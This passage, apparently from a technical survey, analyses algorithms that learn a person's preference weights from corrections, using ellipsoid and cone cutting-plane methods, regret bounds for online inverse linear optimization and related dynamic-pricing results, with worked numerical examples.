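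In the parking example, the deeper cut keeps the parameters with θ·δ ≥ 0.1. This removes the origin, which represents a person who doesn't care about obstruction. The new ellipse has 63% of the old one's area, compared with 77% after the central cut.

The human intervened only because the gain exceeded ε, so the agent could keep only the parameters with (θ + R_t)·δ ≥ ε. This never removes θ*, but the plane can pass arbitrarily close to it, so the proof no longer has a surviving cube. Cutting at ε/2 is a compromise that keeps the cube and makes every cut at least slightly deep. It halves the cube's side, which adds about 152 mistakes to the limit for ten features.

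### How many mistakes are unavoidable

Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force any algorithm, even a randomised one, to make on the order of d·log(1/ε) mistakes. The adversary uses tasks with two actions. One action has all features at zero, and the other has a single feature j equal to 1, so the agent only has to decide whether θ*_j + R_t,j is positive.

The proof draws each weight at random between −1 and 1. The adversary works in phases, asking about each of the d weights once per phase. In the first phase R_t is zero, so the agent has to guess the weight's sign. The answer roughly halves the interval of possible values. In the next phase the adversary chooses R_t so that the remaining interval is again centred on the decision threshold, and what the agent has learned doesn't help it guess. Its chance of a mistake on each question is slightly below one half, because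 an error within ε of the threshold doesn't count.

The adversary continues as long as that chance is above zero, but the proof counts only the phases in which it is at least a quarter. These alone give at least

(d/4)·⌊log₂(2/(5ε))⌋

expected mistakes. With ten features and ε = 0.1 there are two phases and an average of at least five mistakes.

A deterministic agent, such as one running the ellipsoid algorithm, does worse against a similar adversary. The adversary can predict each proposal, so it doesn't have to fix θ* in advance and can always rule that the agent chose wrongly by more than ε. If the interval of possible values for a weight has length L, each mistake shortens it to L/2 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the length falls from 2 to 0.9, then 0.35, then 0.075, which is too short for another mistake. That is three mistakes per weight, or 30 in total for ten weights.

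A Markov decision process can also represent these tasks. The agent starts in the reference state, every other state is a dead end, and the transition probabilities of each action produce the required features. The lower bound therefore holds for decision processes with only two actions.

### Fewer mistakes with the centroid

The gap between 1,065 and 30 comes mostly from the enclosing ellipsoid. Suppose the agent instead stores the exact knowledge set and uses its centroid as the estimate. The argument about the surviving cube doesn't depend on the shape of the set, so it still holds. The starting set is now the cube of half-side 1, and the smallest surviving cube has half-side ε/4, a volume ratio of (4/ε)^d. A cut through the centroid leaves at most 1 − 1/e of the volume, by Grünbaum's theorem, which gives

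M ≤ d·ln(4/ε)/0.459.

For the same example, this bound is 80 mistakes. Like the lower bound, it is proportional to d·log(1/ε) for small ε, and the two differ by a factor of about six in the limit. The bound for the centre of the largest inscribed ellipsoid falls in between. Applying Zhou's volume factor from the previous section to the same surviving cube limits the mistakes to 168.

| Ten features | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
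|---|---|---|
| At most, with the enclosing ellipsoid | 1,065 | 1,571 |
| At most, with the largest inscribed ellipsoid | 168 | 273 |
| At most, with the centroid | 80 | 130 |
| At least, for any deterministic agent | 30 | 60 |
| At least on average, for any agent | 5 | 12.5 |

The drawback is again that the centroid is hard to compute. *A Cutting-plane Method for Semidefinite Programming* (2021) notes that the problem is #P-hard even for polytopes whose corners have only the coordinates 0 and 1. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) calls the centroid method optimal in its number of steps but not implementable, which seems too strong for this application. Exact centroids are easy to compute in up to three dimensions, as *Saddle-Point Problems with a Low-Dimensional Block Do Not Need Accurate Inner Solves* (2026) points out. In higher dimensions, a random walk can approximate the centroid,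 and each cut still removes a constant share of the volume with high probability. With ten features, the set has at most 20 faces from the original cube and 80 from corrections. An ordinary computer can easily sample from a set of that size, and doing so would save the human up to several hundred corrections.

### When the agent designs the tasks

The number of demonstrations need not grow with d if the agent can choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues give a construction that finds every weight to within ε after O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations.

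The agent builds one environment and reuses it. In every state except the reference state, the human can either stay forever or move to the reference state, where the reward is zero. The starting state is random, so the human's policy shows a choice for each state. Staying in state s is worthwhile only if θ*_s + R_t,s ≥ 0. The agent sets R_t,s to the negative of the midpoint of the interval in which θ*_s can lie, then keeps the half that is consistent with the human's choice.

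A single demonstration in the designed environment halves the range of every state's weight at once. It selects one of 2^d policies, so it contains up to d yes-or-no answers. The first four demonstrations narrow the uncertainty in each weight from ±1 to ±1/16, which is enough for ε = 0.1 whether there are ten states or a thousand. The adversary in the lower bound prevents this by offering two actions per task, so that each answer concerns only one weight.

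The count of four is therefore a little misleading as a measure of human effort. With ten states besides the reference state, the four demonstrations contain 40 separate decisions, and the later ones tend to be close to the point where the human is indifferent. Demonstrations take little extra effort when people would have behaved that way anyway, but nobody would otherwise be acting in this environment.

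Amin and Singh had earlier shown that the agent doesn't need task rewards if it controls how actions lead to states. Their method first runs a knockout tournament that pairs up the states and lets the human stay in one or switch to the other, which halves the candidates for the best state with each experiment. A second tournament finds the worst state. For every other state, the human then chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The agent adjusts the odds of each gamble, again by binary search on all states in parallel. The tournaments add a term in log d, for a total of O(log(d/ε)) experiments. The method recovers rewards on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, because nothing fixes their absolute scale.

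Amin and Singh consider such complete control over an environment unrealistic. In their simulations, the experimenter could only add walls to a 10 × 10 grid. The simulated agent had a reward of 10 in one cell, 1 in five others and zero elsewhere. They tried 100 random mazes with several settings of a standard method that infers rewards from behaviour in only one maze. Even with the best combination of maze and settings, the estimated reward for at least one cell was off by more than 5.

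### When mistakes reveal θ*

If an adversary picks the tasks, the agent may stop making mistakes without finding θ*. But Amin and colleagues show that if no possible task could cause another mistake, however the agent breaks ties, then every weight in c_t is within ε of the corresponding weight in θ*.

To see why, suppose weight j is off by more than ε. If R_t = −c_t, the agent values every action at zero. Suppose it must choose between an action whose features are all zero and one with feature j equal to 1 and all others zero. The agent is indifferent, but the human prefers one action by more than ε, so the agent could still make a mistake by picking the other.

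The agent can't learn by waiting whether it has reached this point, since a long run without mistakes may only mean that the tasks were easy. It needs some control over the tasks. Amin and colleagues consider an intermediate case in which the actions are the same in every round but the agent chooses R_t. Setting R_t = −c_t makes all the actions tie. As long as c_t is far enough from θ*, at least one of them is worse than the best by more than ε, and proposing it leads to a correction.

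How close the agent gets depends on how much the K available actions differ. Amin and colleagues subtract the average feature vector from each action's vector, arrange the results as a matrix with d rows and K columns, and define spread(X) as the d-th largest singular value. This is small if the actions barely differ in some direction and zero if they don't differ there at all. After a number of tasks on the order of d²·log(d/ε), every weight is within

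ε·√((K−1)/2) / spread(X)

of its true value. Since K can be enormous for policies, they suggest using only a small, diverse subset of the actions.

The formula's guarantee can be looser than necessary. For example, with ten features, the available actions might be the one with all features zero and the ten with one feature equal to 1 and the rest zero. Then spread(X) is 0.30, and for ε = 0.1 the formula guarantees an accuracy of only 0.74, but the argument about tied actions shows that the error in each weight is at most 0.1 once no mistake is possible.

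The theorem also assumes that the agent breaks ties in favour of a bad action, but the agent can't tell which actions are bad. It could instead propose each of the tied actions in turn, with the same R_t. If the human accepts all K, no two differ by more than ε in value, and the agent has the accuracy guaranteed by the theorem. This requires no extra demonstrations, but the human may have to judge K arbitrary proposals between corrections.

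### Learning from sampled trajectories

So far the human has judged and demonstrated whole policies. In reality, a person sees one run of the agent's policy and responds with one demonstration. Chance affects both, so even a good policy can have an unlucky run. Amin and colleagues therefore have the human judge individual actions. An action in state s counts as a mistake if its value, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, is more than ε below that of the best action in s.

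The human then takes over from that state and shows H steps of optimal behaviour. A demonstration from the beginning would be less useful, because the human might never reach the state where the agent went wrong. The comparison could also be biased, since the human's average reward from the beginning may be lower than the agent's in the runs where an error occurs.

This test is stricter than the original one. An error in a state that the agent almost never reaches has little effect on the average value of its policy, so the original test could miss it, but the new test counts it whenever it occurs. The proof treats the state where the error occurred as the starting state of the task. This is valid because the original guarantee already allows an adversary to choose the starting state, even in response to what the agent does.

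A cut based on a single demonstration can point the wrong way and permanently remove θ*, so the agent waits until it has collected n mistakes. It sums the shares of time the human's trajectories spent in each state, subtracts the shares its own policy would have had from the same states, and makes one central cut with the difference as δ. Each mistake contributes more than ε to the expected value of (θ* − c)·δ. The proof allows ε/3 for the steps the demonstration leaves out after step H and another ε/3 for chance, which leaves an average margin of ε/3 per mistake. The surviving cube is a third of its former width, and the number of updates is at most 2d(d+1)·ln(12√d/ε), or 1,306 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1.

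The margin for chance also depends on how far the ellipsoid's centre c can be from θ*, and c can move outside the original cube. Whenever a weight in c goes above 1 or below −1, the agent makes an extra central cut along that weight. This cut needs no human input and removes only parameters outside the original cube, so it can't remove θ*.

The batch size printed in the theorem is too small. With p as the permitted probability of failure, the theorem sets n to

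ln(4d(d+1)·ln(6√d/ε)/p) / (32ε²),

which is 34 for d = 10, ε = 0.1 and p = 0.05. The proof relies on Azuma's inequality, which limits how far a sum of random errors can stray. Each error can be as large as 4, and their average has to stay below ε/3. Putting these values into the inequality gives

n ≥ 288·ln(4d(d+1)·ln(12√d/ε)/p) / ε²,

or about 313,000. The number 32 seems to have slipped from the numerator into the denominator, and the 9 from squaring ε/3 has dropped out. The theorem's statement that the number of mistakes grows as d²/ε², apart from logarithms, is still correct. But the guarantee for this example becomes about 409 million mistakes instead of about 44,000. A sharper version of the inequality, which uses the fact that each error varies within a range of width 4, lowers n to about 73,000.

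The centre doesn't move while a batch fills up, so the agent could repeat one error tens of thousands of times before learning anything from it. This is a worst case for very noisy environments. If actions have predictable consequences, one demonstration gives the exact shares of time for its H steps, and the agent can update after every mistake. Amin and colleagues ran no experiments that would show where realistic tasks fall between these extremes. Another reviewer of their paper wrote that it was hard to tell at this stage whether the approach would be tractable in interesting domains.

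## Ellipsoidal cones and the rule for leaving them unchanged

In Amin and colleagues' protocol, the human decides whether a loss is large enough to count as a mistake. Besbes and colleagues leave this judgement to the agent. The human shows the best available action after every round, and the agent keeps its set unchanged when it can calculate that its own proposal was nearly optimal. Their algorithm limits regret, the total loss over all rounds, instead of the number of mistakes.

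There is no separate task reward here, so only the direction of θ* affects the human's choices. Besbes and colleagues give θ* length 1 and assume the feature vectors of any two available actions are at most 1 apart, so the loss θ*·δ in a single round is at most 1.

### The circumcentre and the uncertainty angle

The parameters that fit the human's choices form a cone, and the agent needs one direction as its estimate. Besbes and colleagues start with the circumcentre, the direction whose largest angle to any parameter in the cone is as small as possible. That angle is the uncertainty angle α. If α is below 90°, the circumcentre is also the axis of the narrowest round cone that contains all these parameters.

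Suppose the navigation service starts with only the constraint that minutes and turns both have negative weights. The cone is a quadrant, its circumcentre gives the two features equal weight, and α is 45°. Adding the constraint that the user accepts four more minutes to avoid nine turns reduces α to 33°. At the new circumcentre, the penalty for a turn is 1.54 times the penalty for a minute. This figure depends on the units, because measuring time in seconds would change the cone's angles and move its circumcentre.

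The uncertainty angle limits the loss in the next round. Let φ be the angle between θ* and the estimate θ̂, both of length 1, and suppose φ is below 90°. Then θ* = cos φ · θ̂ + sin φ · u for some unit vector u perpendicular to θ̂, so

θ*·δ = cos φ · (θ̂·δ) + sin φ · (u·δ) ≤ sin φ.

The product u·δ is at most 1, and the first term can't be positive because the agent proposed the best action under θ̂. If φ is 90° or more, the loss can reach the maximum of 1. With the circumcentre as the estimate, φ is at most α, so the loss is at most sin α. This bound is 0.54 for the navigation service and 0.95 for an agent with ten features that knows only that no weight is negative.

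If the candidate parameters fill a round cone, no deterministic agent can guarantee a loss below sin α. An adversary can offer two actions whose difference is perpendicular to the cone's axis. One action is better under a parameter in the cone at angle α from the axis, and the other is better under that parameter's mirror image, so the agent could lose sin α whichever action it proposes.

### Why the exact cone is not enough

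Besbes and colleagues show that if an agent recomputes the circumcentre of the exact cone after every correction, its regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds T.

Their counterexample has three features. Each candidate is a positive multiple of (1, u, v), so the cone can be drawn in the (u, v) plane, where it is a triangle with corners at (0, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 0). The circumcentre is the direction (1, 0, 0), which is 45° from all three corners and lies on an edge of the triangle. θ* is the corner with u = 1.

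The adversary offers a choice between doing nothing, whose features are all zero, and an action with features (s, −1, 0), scaled to length 1, where s = 1/(2T). The agent's estimate gives this action a slightly positive value, so the agent proposes it. The human values it at about −0.7 and chooses to do nothing. This correction rules out only the thin strip where u < s. The circumcentre moves to the middle of the new edge, and the adversary repeats this with 2s, 3s and so on in place of s. After 1,000 rounds the agent has lost about 514 in total and has not ruled out any candidate with u above one half.

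Skipping small corrections would not help, because every loss here is large. The agent learns so little because its estimate is on the edge of the cone, where a cut can remove almost nothing.

### Slicing, cutting and rebuilding the cone

Besbes and colleagues therefore enclose the exact cone in an ellipsoidal cone, whose circumcentre is always in the interior. Rotate the coordinates so that the circumcentre lies along the first axis, and write y for the other d − 1 coordinates of θ. The cone consists of every θ with θ₁ ≥ 0 and

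yᵀP⁻¹y ≤ θ₁².

The cone's cross-section at θ₁ = 1 is an ellipsoid in d − 1 dimensions, centered at the origin. The uncertainty angle is the arctangent of the ellipsoid's longest half-axis. An update has four steps.

1. The agent slices the cone at θ₁ = 1. Dividing θ* by its first coordinate gives a point in the slice, with remaining coordinates y*.
2. It cuts the slice. Write δ as (δ₁, δ_y). The human's choice implies δ₁ + δ_y·y* ≥ 0. The agent's estimate is the first axis, so its own proposal implies δ₁ ≤ 0. Together these give δ_y·y* ≥ 0, which is a central cut.
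3. It encloses the remaining half in its MVEE, using the usual formulas in d − 1 dimensions. The result has a new centre a and a new matrix P′.
4. It rebuilds the cone from the rays through this ellipsoid and finds the new circumcentre.

The last step requires computing eigenvectors because the ray through a is generally not the axis of the new cone. The agent forms a d × d matrix with 1 in the top left corner, a along the rest of the first row and column, and aaᵀ − P′ in the remaining block. This matrix has exactly one positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector is the new circumcentre. The other eigenvectors give the cone's remaining axes.

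In the triangle example, the narrowest round cone around the candidates has the unit disc as its slice. The adversary's first correction halves the disc, and the enclosing ellipse is the same as after the first of the two cuts in the plane described earlier. It extends from u = −0.33 to u = 1, or from −18.4° to 45° as angles. The new axis is halfway between these angles, at 13.3°, whereas the ellipse's centre is at 18.4°. With the exact cone and T = 1,000, the same correction moved the estimate by only 0.03°, so the agent learns much faster from the looser set.

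Besbes and colleagues use the eigenvalues of P′ as the squared half-axes of the new cone. These are at least as large as the exact values, so the cone is a little wider than necessary, but the proof is simpler. An implementation has to assign the eigenvalues to the axes in order of size, with the smallest on the narrowest axis, or the new cone may leave out θ*.

### The threshold for skipping an update

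In the example, the first update raises the uncertainty angle from 45° to 49.1°, because the new ellipse is longer along v. Besbes and colleagues limit this side effect with a threshold ε. They scale δ to length 1 and leave the cone as it is whenever

δ_yᵀPδ_y ≤ ε².

The square root of the left side is the largest value of δ_y·y in the slice. In a skipped round, therefore,

θ*·δ = θ₁*(δ₁ + δ_y·y*) ≤ θ₁*·ε ≤ ε,

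because δ₁ ≤ 0 and θ₁* ≤ 1. This shows that the decision was nearly optimal, and the agent can check the condition without knowing θ*. However, the agent does not skip every nearly optimal decision. If the slice is wide along δ_y but θ* happens to be close to the cutting plane, the loss is tiny and the agent updates anyway.

In *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping*, Kitaoka (2026) calls this a threshold-type skip. Kitaoka's own rule skips an update only when the proposal exactly matches the human's action.

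If the agent starts again from the unit disc and every correction concerns only u, the half-axis along u shrinks to 0.088 after six updates. This is below the threshold ε = 0.1, so the agent skips all further corrections of this kind. The other half-axis is then 2.4, and α is 67°.

Without the threshold, the agent would keep cutting. After 20 updates, the slice would have only 0.5% of its original area, but α would be 86.8°. The agent knew at the start that θ* was within 45° of its estimate, and its cone would now give almost no protection against a large loss. The added precision about u would reduce the loss by less than 0.1 per round. Recovery would also be slow, since it takes about 35 cuts along v to undo the stretching from 100 needless cuts along u.

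### Buyers who accept or refuse a price

The threshold is essentially the one in *Feature-Based Dynamic Pricing* (Cohen, Lobel and Paes Leme, 2020), where a seller learns what buyers are willing to pay. Each product has a known feature vector x, and the buyer accepts any price up to θ*·x. The seller sees only whether the buyer accepts. The paper's example is a real estate agent pricing one house after another.

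If the seller's ellipsoid has centre c and matrix P, the buyer's value lies within √(xᵀPx) of c·x, so the range of possible values is 2√(xᵀPx) wide. If the range is wider than ε, the seller asks the middle price, c·x, and either answer gives a central cut. Otherwise the seller asks the lowest price in the range. The buyer is certain to accept, the seller gives up at most ε, and the ellipsoid stays the same.

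Suppose a seller knows the value of a room to within $1,000 and the value of a garden to within $20,000, and these are the half-axes of the ellipsoid. The range of possible values for a three-room house is $6,000 wide without a garden and about $40,400 wide with one. With ε = $10,000, the seller sets a safe price for the house without a garden and uses the house with one to learn.

The seller knows x before choosing a price, so it can check the width and decide whether to risk a refusal. An agent that learns from corrections sees δ only after it has acted, so it can't choose to explore in a particular direction. Besbes and colleagues address this with what they call inverse exploration. Because the estimate is well inside the ellipsoidal cone, an adversary that causes a large loss must also give the agent a useful cut.

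*Online Pricing with Reserve Price Constraint for Personal Data Markets* (2019) proves that learning from cautious prices can make regret proportional to the number of rounds, T. In this variant, a data broker has to respect a minimum price, which can push even a cautious price into the middle of the range, where the buyer's answer would cut the ellipsoid. If the broker uses these answers, an adversary can use half the rounds to force cuts along one feature, which makes the ellipsoid exponentially long in the other directions. The broker then needs a number of rounds proportional to T to narrow it again, and regret builds up during those rounds.

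With the width rule, the regret grows only with the square of the number of features and the logarithm of the number of products. *Feature-Based Dynamic Pricing* shows that the same kind of search over the exact knowledge set has worst-case regret that grows exponentially with the number of features.

The proof for ellipsoids relies on each central cut reducing the volume by at least a fixed factor and on the width rule keeping the shortest half-axis above a positive minimum. An ellipsoid with a small volume and no very short axis can't have a very long one, so eventually no direction is wide enough for the seller to cut.

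The minimum exists because a cut needs a wide direction. If one axis is very short, x must point largely along the longer axes for the range to be wide, and the cut then hardly affects the short one. This also follows from the update formula. Let λ be the smallest eigenvalue of P, let w = √(xᵀPx), and let x_i be the component of x along the axis with eigenvalue λ_i. With λ′ = (1 − 1/d²)λ, the smallest eigenvalue does not fall if

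2/(d+1) · Σ x_i²λ_i²/(λ_i − λ′) ≤ w².

Each λ_i²/(λ_i − λ′) is at most λ_i + (d² − 1)λ. If x has length at most 1, the sum is therefore at most w² + (d² − 1)λ, and the condition holds whenever λ ≤ w²/(2(d+1)). The seller cuts only when w is above ε/2, so once the shortest axis is small enough compared with ε, further cuts can't shorten it.

*Optimal Contextual Pricing in Non-Stationary Environments* (2026) still uses the width rule, exploring only while the range of values is wide, but one of its updates replaces the central cut with a shallow one.

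### From the threshold to a bound on regret

In the inverse problem, the regret is at most 1 in a round with an update and at most ε in a round without one, so the total regret over T rounds is at most the number of updates plus Tε.

Suppose the agent starts from a round cone with α below 90°. Each update multiplies the square of the slice's volume by at most e^(−1/(d−1)). Besbes and colleagues use the eigenvalue lemma from the pricing paper to show that no half-axis falls below ε/(10d). They conclude that after at most 2(d−1)²·ln(10d·tan α/ε) updates, even the longest half-axis is no longer than ε, and the agent skips every later update. Setting ε = d/T limits the total loss in skipped rounds to d, and the regret is at most

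2(d−1)²·ln(10T·tan α) + d.

For ten features with non-negative weights, tan α is 3. The bound is 1,680 for 1,000 rounds and only 2,799 for a million. But an agent can lose at most 1 per round, so the bound is informative only beyond about 1,800 rounds. Setting ε also requires knowing T in advance.

### Starting without a cone

An agent that knows nothing about θ* has an uncertainty angle of 180°, so it has no suitable round cone to start from. Besbes and colleagues solve this by working in a subspace that grows as the agent learns. The first correction implies θ*·δ ≥ 0, so the projection of θ* onto the line through δ can't point away from δ. The uncertainty angle within that one-dimensional subspace is therefore already zero.

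From then on, the agent keeps the subspace spanned by certain earlier difference vectors. Its ellipsoidal cone encloses the projections of all remaining candidates onto this subspace. After each correction, the agent splits δ into its projection onto the subspace and a residual r, and compares the length of r with a second threshold, η = ε/(2d).

If the length of r is at most η, the agent uses only the projection. If the slice's half-width along the projection is at most ε, the agent skips the update, and the loss in that round is at most ε + η. Otherwise it updates the cone. Ignoring r could change the value of δ by up to η, so the agent uses a shallow cut with a margin of η. Since the half-width is above ε, this margin is less than 1/(2d) of the half-width, and the cut is still deep enough to shrink the ellipsoid.

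If r is longer than η, δ contains substantial information about a new direction. The agent adds δ to the vectors that span the subspace and starts again with the narrowest round cone that fits those vectors. This discards the narrowing from earlier cone updates, but it can happen at most d times.

The restarts make the bound much larger. The spanning vectors can be almost parallel, so the new cone can be almost as wide as a half-space. Besbes and colleagues show only that cos α is at least η^(d−1)/d^(3/2), so ln(tan α) can be on the order of d log T. Each cone allows on the order of d² · ln(tan α) updates, or d³ log T, and there can be up to d cones, which gives a regret of O(d⁴ log T). With ten features and the constants in the proof, this bound falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 3.2 million rounds. According to Kitaoka, later algorithms have reduced the bound to O(d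 log T).

The proof in the 2022 version of the paper also has a gap. To justify the shallow cut, it treats the set of θ whose product with the projected δ is at least −η as a cone, which would mean that any θ in the set can be stretched to reach the slice without leaving the set. The set is not a cone, because stretching a short vector can take its product below −η. The projection of θ* can be short, so the cut can remove it.

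For example, suppose the subspace contains the first two of three coordinates, and the cone has its axis along the first and a slice from −1 to 1. Let θ* ≈ (0.3, −0.6η, 0.95) and δ ≈ (0, 1, η). The correction is valid because the human gains about 0.35η by making it. But the cut keeps only points from −η upwards, so it removes the projection of θ*, which lies at −2η when scaled to the slice.

The gap does not affect the result for an agent that starts with a cone, because that result uses no margin. The gap may be repairable, and the later bounds do not rely on this algorithm, so there is little doubt that logarithmic regret is possible without a starting cone.

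### Tests on simulated shoppers

Besbes and colleagues tested both algorithms on a simulated consumer who buys the best bundle of goods within a budget. Prices and budgets change every round, and the agent tries to predict the bundle. In the first experiment, each good had its own non-negative weight. Over 50 simulations, the ellipsoidal cone algorithm had lower average regret than online gradient descent and an exponential weights method, two earlier approaches whose regret bounds grow with √T. This held for 10 goods over 1,000 rounds and for 25 goods over 5,000 rounds.

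In the second experiment, the goods had 10 or 25 features, and the weights could be negative. The exponential weights method does not apply there, and the algorithm with the growing subspace had lower regret than gradient descent.

All these runs are too short for the proven bounds to be informative, so the worst-case analysis does not explain the good results. The tasks were random, which makes the long series of cuts in one direction that stretches a cone unlikely. Besbes and colleagues did not test a version without the threshold, so it is unclear how much skipping updates contributed.

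## Bounding the total loss instead of the number of corrections

The mistake bound for the ellipsoid algorithm doesn't count losses below the tolerance ε. If the loss in each of T rounds is slightly less than ε, the total loss grows in proportion to T. The cone algorithm of Besbes and colleagues limits the total loss to O(d⁴ log T), which grows much more slowly with T but is still unbounded.

In the same year, Gollapudi and colleagues studied the same problem under the name contextual recommendation. After each recommendation, the agent sees the user's best action but never learns its own loss, θ*·δ. Other researchers call the problem online inverse linear optimization, because the agent infers the objective from optimal choices. Below, θ* and all feature vectors have length at most 1 unless stated otherwise.

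### Guessing a hidden point

Gollapudi and colleagues reduced the problem to a game about a hidden point θ*. In each round, the agent names a point θ̂, and an adversary who has seen θ̂ answers with a direction v of length 1. The adversary's only restriction is that (θ* − θ̂)·v can't be negative. The agent loses

r = (θ* − θ̂)·v,

which is the distance from θ* to the hyperplane that passes through θ̂ at right angles to v.

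An agent that can play this game can also make recommendations. It recommends the best action under θ̂ and, after a correction, sets v = δ/|δ|, where |δ| is the length of δ. As before, (θ* − θ̂)·δ ≥ 0, so v is a legal answer. Since θ̂·δ ≤ 0 and |δ| is at most 2,

θ*·δ ≤ (θ* − θ̂)·δ = |δ|·r ≤ 2r.

The user's total loss is therefore at most twice the total loss in the game. Rounds in which δ is zero add no loss, and the agent leaves them out of the game.

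The loss in the game is larger than the user's actual loss. In the navigation example, the service guessed weights of (−1, −0.2) and the correction was (4, −9). If the true weights are (−1, −0.6), the user lost 1.4 from the service's proposal, but the loss in the game, (θ* − θ̂)·δ, is 3.6. The other 2.2 is the amount by which the service's guess favoured the wrong route. A known task reward cancels in the subtraction, so the game also covers problems that include one.

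### Centroids and John ellipsoids

One of Gollapudi and colleagues' algorithms stores the exact knowledge set, enlarges it by 1/T in every direction, and uses the centroid of the enlarged set as θ̂. The algorithm's total loss is O(d log T). Roughly, this is because the enlarged set always contains a ball of radius 1/T, so its volume can fall by a factor of at most about T^d. Each cut across a wide part of the set removes a fixed share of the volume, so there can be only on the order of d log T such cuts. In all other rounds, the set is so thin along δ that the loss is at most on the order of d/T, and these losses add up to at most order d.

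Gollapudi and colleagues' other algorithm chooses θ̂ by fitting a John ellipsoid to the knowledge set. Its bound, exp(O(d log d)), does not depend on T, so the total loss is finite even if the agent makes recommendations forever. But if the hidden constant is 1, the bound for ten features is 10 billion, and 10·ln T doesn't reach that until T is about e^1,000,000,000. They left open whether any agent could have a bound that is independent of T and polynomial in d.

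### Replacing the knowledge set with a matrix

The centroid method also becomes slow, because every correction adds a face to the knowledge set. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (*Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, 2025) estimate that it takes at least d⁵T³ operations per round. With ten features and 1,000 rounds, that is 10¹⁴ operations for each recommendation, ignoring constant factors.

In 2017, Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider had already avoided storing a set by using online gradient descent. After each correction, their agent shifts θ̂ a little in the direction of δ. This method is fast, but the bound on its total loss grows with √T.

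Sakaue and colleagues reduced this to O(d log T) with the online Newton step, an existing method that also keeps a d × d matrix. After each correction, the agent adds a multiple of δδᵀ to the matrix. It uses the matrix to take shorter steps in directions where it has already received many corrections.

For each round, let y = (θ − θ̂)·δ and define the function

f(θ) = −ηy + η²y²,

where η is 1/5 divided by the largest possible value of y. At θ = θ̂ the function is zero. At θ = θ*, y is not negative, so the squared term is at most a fifth of ηy, and f(θ*) ≤ −(4/5)ηy. The online Newton step guarantees that the sum of f(θ̂) over all rounds exceeds the sum of f(θ*) by at most O(d log T). The sum of y at θ*, and with it the total loss, is therefore also O(d log T). In a general learning problem y can be negative, and then the positive and negative values cancel in the linear term but not in the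 squared one. The better bound comes from the fact that the user's choices never point the wrong way.

The online Newton step has to project θ̂ back onto the set of allowed parameters, which takes on the order of d³ operations for a ball. In March 2026, Sakaue removed the projection. Rescaling θ̂ by a positive number doesn't change which action is best, so θ̂ doesn't need to stay inside any particular set. An update now takes on the order of d² operations, with the same O(d log T) bound.

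### Removing the logarithm

The factor log T is not inherent in the problem. If we plot the number of rounds whose loss exceeds ε against ε, the area under the curve is the total loss. An agent that uses the centroid can keep this number to the order of d·log(1/ε), but only for one ε fixed in advance. An agent that did so for every ε at once would have a total loss on the order of d, because the area under log(1/ε) between 0 and 1 is 1.

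In August 2026, Dewasurendra combined all the scales and proved an O(d) bound. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a weighted vote. At each scale, many tests accept or reject each action, and the agent recommends the action with the most support. According to Kitaoka, the vote needs up to ⌈log₂T⌉·(12T)^d weights, which is about 6 × 10⁴¹ for ten features and 1,000 rounds. The winning action also may not be the best under any single θ̂, so this agent can't show the user an estimate of their preferences.

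Cai and colleagues obtained O(d) in September 2026 with an agent that has an explicit estimate and uses about d² operations per round. It starts with θ̂ = 0 and the identity matrix as H. After each correction it computes s = √(vᵀH⁻¹v) and updates

H' = H + vvᵀ/(6d·s)

θ̂' = θ̂ + H'⁻¹v/(2√3·d).

H has the same role as the inverse of the ellipsoid's matrix P, and the central cut from earlier looks similar when written in terms of H:

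H' = (1 − 1/d²)·(H + 2/(d−1) · vvᵀ/s²).

Both updates add a multiple of vvᵀ. The ellipsoid method then multiplies the result by 1 − 1/d², which widens the ellipsoid enough to enclose the whole kept half. Cai and colleagues' agent doesn't need this factor because it doesn't have to enclose anything. Repeated corrections about one feature therefore can't make it less certain about the others. The ellipsoid and cone algorithms skip updates to avoid that loss of certainty.

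Dividing by s removes the logarithm. In the proof, each round adds a term proportional to s². With a single feature, H is a number and s² is 1/H. If the agent added a constant to H each round, H would grow like t, and the terms would sum to about log T. Dividing by s makes H grow like t², and the sum of 1/t² is finite. For any number of features, Cai and colleagues bound the sum of s² using the trace of H^(−1/2), which starts at d, falls every round and can't become negative. The user's total loss is then at most 12√3·d, or about 208 for ten features.

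They also consider action sets that vary in only k directions, for example because most features are the same for every available route. The agent doesn't need to know k. It starts with a small guess, and whenever the corrections span that many directions, it doubles the guess and restarts from θ̂ = 0. Its total loss is at most 84k. An automated system based on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro found the main proof, and the researchers checked it.

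### Stretches that the agent can undo

With 100 features, each correction moves the estimate θ̂ of Cai and colleagues' agent by at most 0.0029. If θ* is at distance 1 from the starting point and every answer has the same direction v, the agent needs at least 346 corrections to reach θ* and accumulates a total loss of at least 173 on the way.

*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) lowered the bound to O(√d) later that September. The expected total loss is at most 2²¹·√d, about 6.6 million for ten features. The algorithm is not practical. The agent compares actions in pairs, using matrices whose rows correspond to polynomials in d variables, then solves a linear program for a probability distribution over the actions and draws one at random. With ten features, the largest matrix already has about 2.5 billion rows in the first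 round. Sakaue proves that each round's computation ends but gives no polynomial bound on its running time.

In October 2026, Gupta and colleagues proved that a deterministic agent running in polynomial time can keep the total loss below 13√d. They kept the matrix H but made its changes reversible. A "stretch" is a term the agent has added to H along a past direction v, which shortens later steps in that direction.

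1. The agent starts with θ̂ = 0, H equal to the identity matrix and no stretches.
2. It recommends the best action under θ̂. If the user follows the recommendation, nothing changes.
3. After a correction, it moves θ̂ in the direction H⁻¹v for a time β = 1/(3√d).
4. Each stretch has a slab around the point where the agent made it, bounded by two planes at right angles to its own direction. When θ̂ reaches the edge of a slab, the agent removes that stretch from H and spends the remaining time moving in the new direction.
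5. At the end of the move, the agent computes s² = vᵀH⁻¹v, adds the stretch vvᵀ/(8s²) to H, and gives it a slab of half-width 4βs² centred on the new θ̂.

With 100 features, β is 1/30. Suppose again that every answer has the same direction and θ* is at distance 1. Without removals, each stretch would shorten the next step by a ninth, so θ̂ could never move farther than 9β, or 0.3. The agent would then lose at least 0.7 in every round. With removals, θ̂ reaches the edge of the first slab during the seventh correction. From then on, the agent discards old stretches about as fast as it adds new ones, and each correction moves θ̂ by about half of β. θ̂ covers the whole distance in about 60 corrections, and the agent loses about 29 in total.

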